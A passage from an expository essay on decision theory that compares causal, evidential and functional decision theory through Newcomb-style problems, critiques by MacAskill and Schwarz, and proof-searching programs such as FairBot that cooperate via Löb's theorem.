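where the sum runs over all the positions. The agent also needs an estimate of how its act would affect what happens in each position. If every response is smooth enough to have a derivative, CDT permits exactly those policies at which the expected payoff in advance doesn't slope upwards in the direction of any one act.

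The best policy always passes this test, but the worst can pass too, because the payoff is flat at a minimum as well as at a maximum. In one example, Dorothea decides whether to cooperate with her twin Theodora, whose behaviour partly follows Dorothea's. Given how Theodora responds, CDT permits three policies.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected payoff in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
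| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available, and the middle one is the worst. The rule therefore removes the conflict between CDT and the best policy but doesn't guarantee that a causalist will follow that policy.

The rule can still help with problems where causalists lose money. Cooper and colleagues consider a version of the Adversarial Offer in which the seller runs four simulations and leaves both boxes empty unless all four agree. The best policy is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time, which earns roughly a cent on average. CDT with these credences permits that policy.

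Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule can always succeed if a predictor's response jumps when the policy changes only slightly, as the response of Death's sister did. They call a rule reasonable if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that may exist, and none to positions that can't arise. They also show that their results hold only if the choices in different positions are randomized independently.

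### When nothing is being simulated

The general rule applies whatever mechanism links the agent to the prediction. If the predictor reads the agent's genes, the rule would still have the agent give some credence to being the prediction, even though the predictor hasn't run anything that could think. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, but a causalist has little reason to accept this about a genetic test. The credences also look more like a mathematical device than beliefs about where one is, since infinitely many choices of ρ lead to the same policies. For example, the agent facing the 75% predictor could equally imagine that the predictor always runs a simulation but ignores the result half the time. Its credence in being the simulation would then be 1/2 instead of 1/3, and CDT would permit the same policies.

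Neal's own argument doesn't extend to simulations without consciousness. He treats them like predictions from categories, because an agent that knows it is conscious knows that it isn't such a simulation. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, even if the predictor is almost always right. His conclusion about near-perfect predictors therefore depends on functionalism or a similar view.

An agent that is unsure about functionalism may still have to take one box. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulation is conscious, the thirder's rule gives it a credence of about 0.0099 that it is the simulation, and the expected payoff from taking one box is about $8,900 higher than from taking both. The difference is this large mainly because $1,000,000 is so much more than $1,000. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, the agent would have to think the simulation was more likely than not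 to be conscious. The same arithmetic raises some doubt about Neal's verdict about categories, which requires the agent to be at least 99.9% sure that nobody is secretly simulating it. The agent probably can be that sure, given present technology and a predictor who is wrong a fifth of the time.

### Has the problem changed?

A two-boxer can object that the agent in Newcomb's problem knows the boxes are already full or empty, while an agent that might be a simulation doesn't. Neal concedes that simulation arguably breaks his own conditions for the problem. If it does, he thinks a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. If it doesn't, CDT recommends taking one box in that problem. Either way, one-boxers can't use the predictor's extreme accuracy as evidence against CDT.

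A predictor who relies on simulation can be accurate about causalists who care about the original's winnings only if they don't know whether they are the original or the simulation. The two-boxer could stipulate that the agent knows it is the original. But if the simulation can also tell what it is, perhaps because it notices flaws in its surroundings, such a causalist would take one box as the simulation and both boxes as the original. The original would leave with $1,001,000, and the predictor would be wrong about every agent who reasoned this way.

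Someone can still stipulate a nearly perfect predictor without explaining how it works, as Nozick did. Neal's argument gives a causalist grounds for distrusting intuitions about such a case, though it doesn't show that the case is incoherent. The argument helps less against moderately accurate predictors. For example, the seller in the Adversarial Offer might rely only on a record of how people tend to choose, and a causalist who knows this has no reason to think they might be a simulation.

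## Can an agent reason about the procedure it shares with its predictor?

The simulation argument works only for an agent that can't tell whether it is the original. Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to recommend one box even to an agent that knows it is the original and that the opaque box is already full or empty. FDT treats a decision as the output of a procedure, and says the agent should choose the output that would be best wherever that procedure is run or modelled. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, and Soares and Levinstein defended it in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

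### Choosing an output

If two people on opposite sides of the world enter 6288 + 1048 into working calculators, both will see 7336, although neither calculator affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two displays subjunctive dependence, because both depend on the same function. They think the same relation holds between an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of the agent. Coincidental similarities don't count as subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

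The expected utility of an act under FDT is

F(A) = Σ P(S | do(procedure outputs A)) × u(A, S)

where "do" marks an intervention. A causalist intervenes on the act instead, which leaves the prediction as it was. Soares and Levinstein put the difference in a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, if the procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model of it almost certainly did too. F therefore equals the evidential value V, and the agent takes one box. In Khan's version of Death in Damascus, Death will probably be wherever the procedure sends the agent. F again equals V, which is 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing, so the agent stays. The deliberating causalist, by contrast, ended up undecided.

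In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, suppose each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting is dominant, as two-boxing is in Newcomb's problem, because it earns $1,000 more whatever the other player does. A causalist therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each gets $1,000. Under FDT, the two choices are a single output, so the agent compares only $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

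EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems. The two differ when an act is evidence of something that doesn't depend on the procedure. For example, having a gene that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes doesn't depend on how a person decides, so under FDT someone who enjoys smoking should smoke.

Soares and Levinstein prefer an example in which the metatickle defence can't help the evidentialist. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows the truth, writes to her only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that the house is free of termites, so an evidentialist pays. But her procedure affects only whether a letter comes, not whether she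 has termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, homeowners who would pay lose $100,900 on average and those who would refuse lose $100,000. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

FDT differs from both causal and evidential decision theory when the agent can already see what the predictor did. If both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million, FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, even if the agent never committed to doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a problem of Parfit's. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue a hitchhiker from the desert only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 when they reach the city. Once in the city, a causalist or evidentialist has no reason to pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them to die. A hitchhiker who follows FDT would pay, so he usually gets the ride.

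| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Death in Damascus | Undecided | Stay | Stay |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking gene, no metatickle | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Transparent boxes, million in view | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

Soares and Levinstein also look for a problem in which even a two-boxer might prefer a dominated act. The agent can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or climb Mount Olympus, and Death can foresee which the agent will choose. The climb is expensive, but anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk with the gods.

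| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Each city beats Olympus in every column, so no standard version of CDT allows climbing Olympus. If Death never errs, F is 0 for each city and 500 for Olympus. Causalists can defend going to a city exactly as they defend two-boxing, but, as with the Frustrater, they can't say that Death has withheld the better outcomes, because one of the cities is always safe.

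FDT doesn't always recommend the intuitive act. In Joyce's version of the Murder Lesion problem, a fifth of the population has the lesion, shooting is worth −30 to those who have it and 10 to those who don't, and two-thirds of shooters have it. Soares and Levinstein suppose that the lesion sometimes overrides a person's reasoning. When it doesn't, the decision carries no information about the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and FDT recommends it. They add that the verdict could differ if the lesion worked in another way.

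### Supposing that a fixed procedure gave a different answer

A deterministic procedure f, given a problem x, always returns the same act, b. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* explains that to find out whether b is best, the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) were another act, c. But f(x) mathematically cannot be c. Soares and Levinstein concede that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by giving the agent a ready-made graph of what depends on its output.

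In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published objections he had raised while refereeing a paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, falsely supposing that the procedure outputs "both boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million. If the agent kept its other mathematical beliefs to avoid this, its credences would violate the laws of probability, because those beliefs entail that the supposition is false. Schwarz also asks how far the supposition extends. If supposing a different answer in one problem meant supposing different answers in others, the agent might choose an act in the first problem because of the benefits of another act in another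 problem.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that if 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336, the laws of nature would have to be so different that there might be no atoms, and therefore no boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician doesn't know which side of an open conjecture is impossible, whereas an agent that understands FDT may be almost certain that it will take one box and must still suppose that it outputs "both". In comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski points to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims, but admits that it has so far yielded only the kind of conditional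 probabilities an evidentialist uses. He calls the problem grave but thinks every theory faces it, since a causalist that is a computer program also has to consider acts that its code rules out.

Schwarz denies that a causalist needs impossible suppositions. A causalist who imagines taking one box imagines that their decision function outputs "one box", and an agent with such a decision function could have existed. He asks why FDT doesn't use the same kind of supposition, since the agent could simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box.

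Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines having a different decision function. They reply that the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who modelled its actual function had modelled the new one. This is easy to imagine of a predictor who examined the agent, because she would have found the new function, but not of a copy in another room, because changing one player would leave the other as it was. Schwarz's suggestion therefore seems to let FDT recommend one-boxing without much difficulty, but cooperation with a copy still depends on the impossible supposition.

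### When are two systems running the same procedure?

Most predictors don't run anyone's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor can beat chance by asking people where they come from. MacAskill argues that FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, and that this makes it less appealing, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. Soares and Levinstein accept this verdict for a predictor who goes by eye colour. FDT's recommendation therefore matches Neal's when the predictor relies on categories. FDT may also fail to protect the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. If the seller uses only a record of how people tend to choose, the buyer has little reason to think that her forecast depends on his procedure, and he may buy a box just as a causalist would.

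Soares and Levinstein are less strict about Death, who may simply look people up in an appointment book. They say that if the book is reliable, its contents depend on the agent's procedure. Presumably they mean that if the procedure had a different output, the book's contents would have been different but the agent's eyes would have been the same colour. But this distinction relies on supposing that the procedure had a different output, and there is still no theory of such suppositions.

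MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which procedure a physical system is running. He describes a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. It might be computing the negative of each sum, or a minus sign might mean "positive" in that country, in which case both calculators run the same algorithm. Under a loose standard for matching procedures, the agent would even have to imagine the US economy changing along with its choice if some part of the economy happened to mirror its procedure.

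Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude the economy. He thinks we need facts about computation anyway, because whether a creature is suffering seems to depend on what its brain computes. This argument won't persuade anyone who rejects that view of the mind. He accepts that FDT takes both boxes against a weak predictor, and suggests that dependence can be partial. If a tenth of Scots make their choice because of the same fairy tale, a Scot who supposes she chose differently might have to suppose that they did too.

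Partial dependence also helps with another of MacAskill's objections, that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. As we gradually make a physical process more like a predictor, the advice must at some point switch from two boxes to one. Let Δ be the amount by which supposing the output "one box" instead of "both boxes" raises the chance of the million. The calculation is then the same as for binding. If Δ grows smoothly, so does the value of one-boxing, and the advice switches when Δ passes 0.001. Demski points out that any theory's advice changes suddenly when one act becomes better than another. Finding Δ is the bigger problem. We could measure the effect of binding by experiment, but nobody can make a mathematical function give a different output. This is why MacAskill calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

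### Accepting a loss in plain sight

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent can see the bomb, and the predictor, who is long dead, left a note saying she had predicted "right". The agent is the only person in the universe, so reputation doesn't matter. According to MacAskill, FDT requires the agent to take the left box and burn to death.

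The reasoning is easy to follow from the start of the story. Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing $10 billion. Agents who would take the left box even if they saw a bomb almost never see one, and they lose a hundred-trillionth of a dollar on average. Agents who would take the right box instead nearly always lose $100.

MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation in this case violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state it is in and what each act would yield, it should take the act that yields most. Schwarz says much the same about someone who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT may forbid paying because people who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed, but this person is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

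Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. In their example, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise cause $1,000,000 of damage. She never misses anyone who would pay, but occasionally threatens someone who wouldn't. If she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, and FDT recommends it even to a victim who is holding her letter. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and the victim should pay. (They give the second rate as 0.011%, which is a slip.)

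Demski compares the agent in front of the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet that was still worth taking because the odds were excellent. He thinks that whoever describes a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it and judge them by how they do across all the ways it might have gone. But unlike the gambler, the agent can still back out, because it hasn't yet touched the left box. The comparison supports committing to the left box before the prediction, which a causalist would also recommend. It doesn't explain why an agent that never made this commitment should act as if it had.

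MacAskill also suspects that judging acts from the agent's standpoint at the start means ignoring what she has learned since. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but discovered that she prefers hummus would still have to eat avocado. Demski answers convincingly that the agent chooses a plan covering everything it might learn, and the best plan is to eat whichever sandwich it turns out to like. Following the plan differs from acting on up-to-date beliefs only in special cases, such as when a predictor has responded to the plan.

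Another commenter, Wei Dai, asks what the predictor's simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, an agent that sees one can infer that it isn't the simulation, and it can take the right box without affecting the forecast. FDT requires the left box only if the simulation saw a bomb too. In that case, an agent that is disposed to take the left box and sees a bomb should conclude that it is almost certainly the simulation. If it cares about the original, it has an ordinary causal reason to take the left box. Dai notes that an agent that cares only about itself, as he thinks many people do, has no such reason. A reader of Schwarz's blog similarly suggested that a blackmail victim who refuses to pay is probably a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's calculations. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

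Schwarz's own example, Procreation, involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. His father faced the same choice and probably followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to him, a life with children 4 and never having existed 0. FDT then recommends having children if there is more than a 60% chance that his father would have remained childless had FDT recommended it. But the man already exists, and his decision can't change that. A defender of FDT objected that the story is contradictory if each generation certainly copies the last. Schwarz answered that he meant only a strong tendency, and that he sees no sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

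Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, but they admit they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone punishes everybody who does what a copy of an FDT agent does. The FDT agent then always loses, even though the punishment depends only on how people act. Schwarz adds that a causalist won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

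MacAskill and Schwarz both think causalists can get most of what FDT offers without accepting its verdicts about acts. MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts and to dispositions, as causalists do when they recommend becoming a one-boxer and then taking both boxes. Schwarz would build a causalist with different desires. One that cares about its copy's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate, and one too proud to give in will rarely be blackmailed. Demski replies that a causalist would rewrite itself to handle future predictors, while an agent following FDT would not change itself. This stability is an advantage for someone designing an agent, but, as Kagan's point about Gauthier suggested, it doesn't settle which acts are rational.

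### Two programs that look for proofs

An agent that can read another's procedure and prove things about it can reason about that procedure without supposing anything impossible. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code and then play once. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

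Earlier researchers had described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe but fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code makes both copies defect. A more flexible program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot can't be exploited as long as everything it can prove is true.

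Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's proof search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this using Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system contains a proof of □φ → φ, where □φ means "there is a proof of φ in the system", then it also contains a proof of φ.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". Then the following are all provable:

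1. □A → B and □B → A
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B)
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B)
4. □(A and B) → (A and B)
5. A and B

Line 1 comes from reading the two programs, and line 2 follows from it. Line 3 holds because a proof of both claims yields a proof of each. Line 4 combines lines 2 and 3 and has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so line 5 follows. Each FairBot can therefore find the proof it searches for.

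The theorem's proof uses a self-referring sentence ψ, constructed to be provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", written □ψ → φ. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ. So is □ψ, because a proof can be checked mechanically. Together these give a proof of φ, so □ψ → □φ. Combined with the assumption that □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ. Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, we have proved ψ. That makes □ψ true, and φ follows.

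The two programs would also match each other if both defected. They cooperate instead because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Barasz and colleagues show that the argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. However, FairBot fails to exploit a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could do so safely. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

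No real computer can search every possible proof. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a FairBot that stops searching after checking all proofs of up to k characters. He reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists failed to predict how two of these bots would play against each other. The bots cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the claim that they cooperate when the limit is k. One can prove from the code that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's version of Löb's theorem then gives a proof of p(k) for all k above some threshold.

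The bounded version works because the required proof grows much more slowly than the limit. Writing the number k takes only about log k characters, and the rest of the argument is the same for every k. With reasonably efficient proof-checking, the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided that each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer.

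### Can the other player's move be treated as independent?

Critch imagines the two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other. If a player has a credence of c that its opponent will cooperate, and treats the opponent's move as independent of its own, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth

3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c

so defecting always looks better by 1. But this calculation counts on a chance of getting 3, and nobody can get 3 from a FairBot. It cooperates only after proving that its opponent does, so an opponent that defects always gets 1. Critch concludes that a player facing FairBot can't treat its own decision as independent of FairBot's.

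This is clearly right for whoever writes the player's code, and a causalist can agree. The opponent reads the code before it moves, so submitting FairBot instead of a program that always defects helps to cause the opponent's cooperation. The result is less troubling for a causalist who asks what a player should print once both programs have finished their searches. The causalist is then asking about an act that the code doesn't allow, and can reply, as with the infallible predictor, that one may compare an act with an alternative one is certain not to take. FairBot never makes this comparison, because it doesn't calculate utilities. Its success therefore shows that it is a good program to submit, but not that FDT correctly explains why.

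### Finding out the prediction and doing the opposite

FairBot matches the move it can prove its opponent will make. An agent could instead learn what someone has predicted it will do and do the opposite, taking both boxes if the prediction is one box and one box if the prediction is both.

A predictor is never right about this agent if the agent can read the forecast. A forecast f is correct only if a(f) = f, where a(f) is what the agent does after reading f, and the agent's rule ensures that a(f) is never f. A better model of the agent wouldn't help, because even a predictor with a perfect model would know that any forecast she could make would be wrong. Announcing a probability doesn't help much either. If the agent takes both boxes whenever the announced chance of one-boxing is at least a half, and one box otherwise, the announcement will always be off by at least a half.

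The agent might try to get the forecast by running the predictor's program. If that program works by running the agent, each will wait for the other and neither will finish. The agent could instead search for a proof that it will take one box, and take both if it finds one. But finding the proof would make its conclusion false, so no such proof exists if the formal system proves only truths.

None of this affects Newcomb's problem, because the opaque box hides the forecast. The agent sees the same thing whether that box is full or empty, so its act can't vary with the forecast. A predictor who knows what the agent does when faced with a closed box can therefore be right every time, even if the agent is determined to prove her wrong.

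Transparent boxes reveal the forecast, so it matters what the predictor is forecasting. In Schwarz's version, the predictor fills the second box if she predicts that the agent will in fact take only that box. Contrary agents take both boxes when they see the million and only the second when they don't, so she is always wrong about them. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by having her predict what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. She can correctly predict that a contrary agent would take both, so she leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

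The strategy works better against Death. An agent that could read his appointment book would go to the other city and live. But the book would then be unreliable about that agent, so the original problem, in which Death is nearly always right, could not arise. Death in Damascus therefore requires that the agent can't read the book in time, just as Newcomb's problem requires a closed box.

### Does an idle step turn causal decision theory into FDT?

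Stuart Armstrong argues that Joyce's version of CDT, in which the agent deliberates until it reaches equilibrium, is already part of the way to FDT. In *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, survival is worth 1,000, fleeing costs 1 and Death is never wrong. If x is the agent's chance of fleeing and y is the chance that Death is in Aleppo, the agent's causal expected utility is

1,000 × (x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y) − x

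This changes with x at a rate of 999 − 2,000y, so the agent settles when x and y are both 0.4995, as Soares and Levinstein found for the same payoffs.

Armstrong then adds a step that he thinks should make no causal difference. The agent outputs a number X between 0 and 1 instead of choosing a city. An outside process draws a random number Z from the same range, and the agent flees if Z is less than X. Death foresees both numbers. When the agent considers outputting x, it realises that Death will be in Aleppo exactly when Z is less than x. It is therefore sure to die and will pay the fare with probability x, so the output is worth −x. The best output is 0, which means staying in Damascus, as under FDT.

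A causalist wouldn't calculate the value of an output this way. Suppose the agent is sure that it will output 0. It is then sure that Death is in Damascus, and outputting 1 would take it to Aleppo, where it would survive, for a value of 999. So 0 isn't ratifiable. More generally, if the agent is sure that it will output x₀, the causal expected utility of outputting x is

1,000 × |x − x₀| − x

and whatever x₀ is, either 0 or 1 looks better. The agent can settle only when its credence is 0.4995 that it will output 1 and 0.5005 that it will output 0. This is the answer it had before Armstrong added the step.

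Armstrong recognises that the agent could reason like this, but objects that it would then treat two different opponents alike. He imagines Average Death, who knows how likely the agent is to choose each output but not which one it will choose, and who picks a city at random using the same probabilities. Joyce requires agents to use all the relevant information they can freely get, and Armstrong thinks the difference between Death and Average Death is relevant.

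A causalist can use that information to predict that it will die if it faces Death and survive about half the time if it faces Average Death. But Joyce's requirement covers only evidence about what the agent's acts are likely to cause, and the agent's output has no causal effect on where either opponent is. Even with the extra step, the complaint is essentially the one about refusing Ahmed's coin. The argument doesn't lead specifically to FDT either, since −x is also the evidential value of outputting x.

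Armstrong had withdrawn an earlier version, *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus*, because he had set the two probabilities equal before differentiating rather than after. Setting them equal first amounts to assuming that Death's location changes along with the agent's choice. The corrected argument contains the same assumption, because the agent revises its opinion about Death for each output it considers. Armstrong finds it "daft" that the agent may treat its leanings, but not the number it is about to output, as evidence about Death. A causalist can answer that the agent has already observed its leanings but is still choosing the number.
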